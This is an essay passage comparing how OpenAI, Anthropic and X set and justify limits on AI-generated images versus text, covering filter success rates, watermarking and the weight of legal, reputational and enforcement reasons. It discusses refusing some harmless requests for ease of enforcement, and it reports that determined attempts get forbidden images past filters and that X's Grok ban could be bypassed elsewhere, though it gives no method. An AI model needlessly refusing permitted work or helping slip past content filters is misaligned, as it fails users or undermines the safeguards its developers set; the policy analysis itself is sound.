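Small differences in policy matter because people now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. If one request in 100,000 were a determined attempt to get a forbidden image, and 1.09 per cent of those attempts succeeded, as in the tests of Sunburst, more than 400 forbidden images would get through every week. The share of bad requests is hypothetical, and the success rate comes from the previous version, but even a good filter will let some harmful images through at this volume.

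### Anthropic and X

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. Anthropic sets a few absolute bans in the constitution and otherwise asks Claude to imagine everyone who might send the same message.

Under that method, the medium matters only if it changes who asks or what they can do with the result. A novelist's request for a chapter in which an invented president takes a bribe should be easy to approve, because hardly anyone could misuse the chapter. A request for a fake newspaper report about a real senator should face nearly as much suspicion as a request for a fake recording. The drawback is that outsiders can't tell from the document whether a request will be granted, whereas anybody could understand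 Sora's rule about public figures.

After the Grok scandal, X banned images of real people in revealing clothing, whether or not the images looked realistic. The ban initially applied only to Grok's public account, so users could still get a banned image by asking for it elsewhere.

The marking of AI-generated content also varies by medium. Sora put a visible, moving watermark on videos that users downloaded. For Images 2.5, OpenAI lists only invisible marks: metadata recording the file's origin, and SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. A photorealistic still could fool someone in a group chat as easily as a video could, and an invisible mark helps only people who check for it.

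### How good the companies' reasons are

The limit on biological information is the best supported. OpenAI had an expert examine outputs, found a small danger, and later measured the models' abilities directly. Its statements about realism have no comparable support. They are plausible, and other researchers' experiments suggest that better fakes are more credible, but OpenAI doesn't estimate in its system cards how much more harm a given gain in realism would do. OpenAI also hasn't always assumed that the more lifelike medium is riskier, since it once rated GPT-4o's voice as less of a persuasion risk than its text.

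The adult-mode plan matches legal risk more closely than it matches measured harm. The heaviest penalties for sexual material mostly concern images, and a company can avoid many of them by producing only text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, alongside preventing serious harm to users and others.

A company can properly set stricter limits on images to avoid lawsuits, but a legislator can't cite those limits as evidence that images are more harmful. The company may only have been responding to an earlier law, which would make the argument circular. Legal risk from text is also growing, as the lawsuits over deaths after long ChatGPT conversations show, so the legal case for treating text as the safe medium is weaker than it was in 2025.

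Reputation is a worse guide to harm because it depends on what other people see. A fake nude posted in public can be on the news within hours, while a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot may stay hidden for months. A company that cared only about its reputation would be strictest where the public can most easily see the harm. X restricted Grok's public account before its private app, which fits this pattern, though there may also have been technical reasons. OpenAI eventually faced reputational pressure over text too, when the press reported its advisers' warnings about erotic chats.

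Ease of enforcement is a serious argument for blocking all explicit pictures. A system that does so only has to recognise nudity and sex. A system that allows such pictures of invented adults must also determine whether the person is invented, whether they are an adult, and whether any real person shown consented. A face alone doesn't show any of this, and the person whose consent matters is usually not there to ask. In text, a name often shows that a story is about a real person, though a user can leave the name out and add it later.

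This can justify refusing some harmless requests too, as long as the developer admits it does so for convenience and checks whether the limit is still needed. OpenAI did this to some extent with Sora. It first banned nearly all uploaded photos of people, then replaced the ban with consent statements and tighter filters. It didn't publish how many people misused Sora under either rule, so other developers can't tell which was better.
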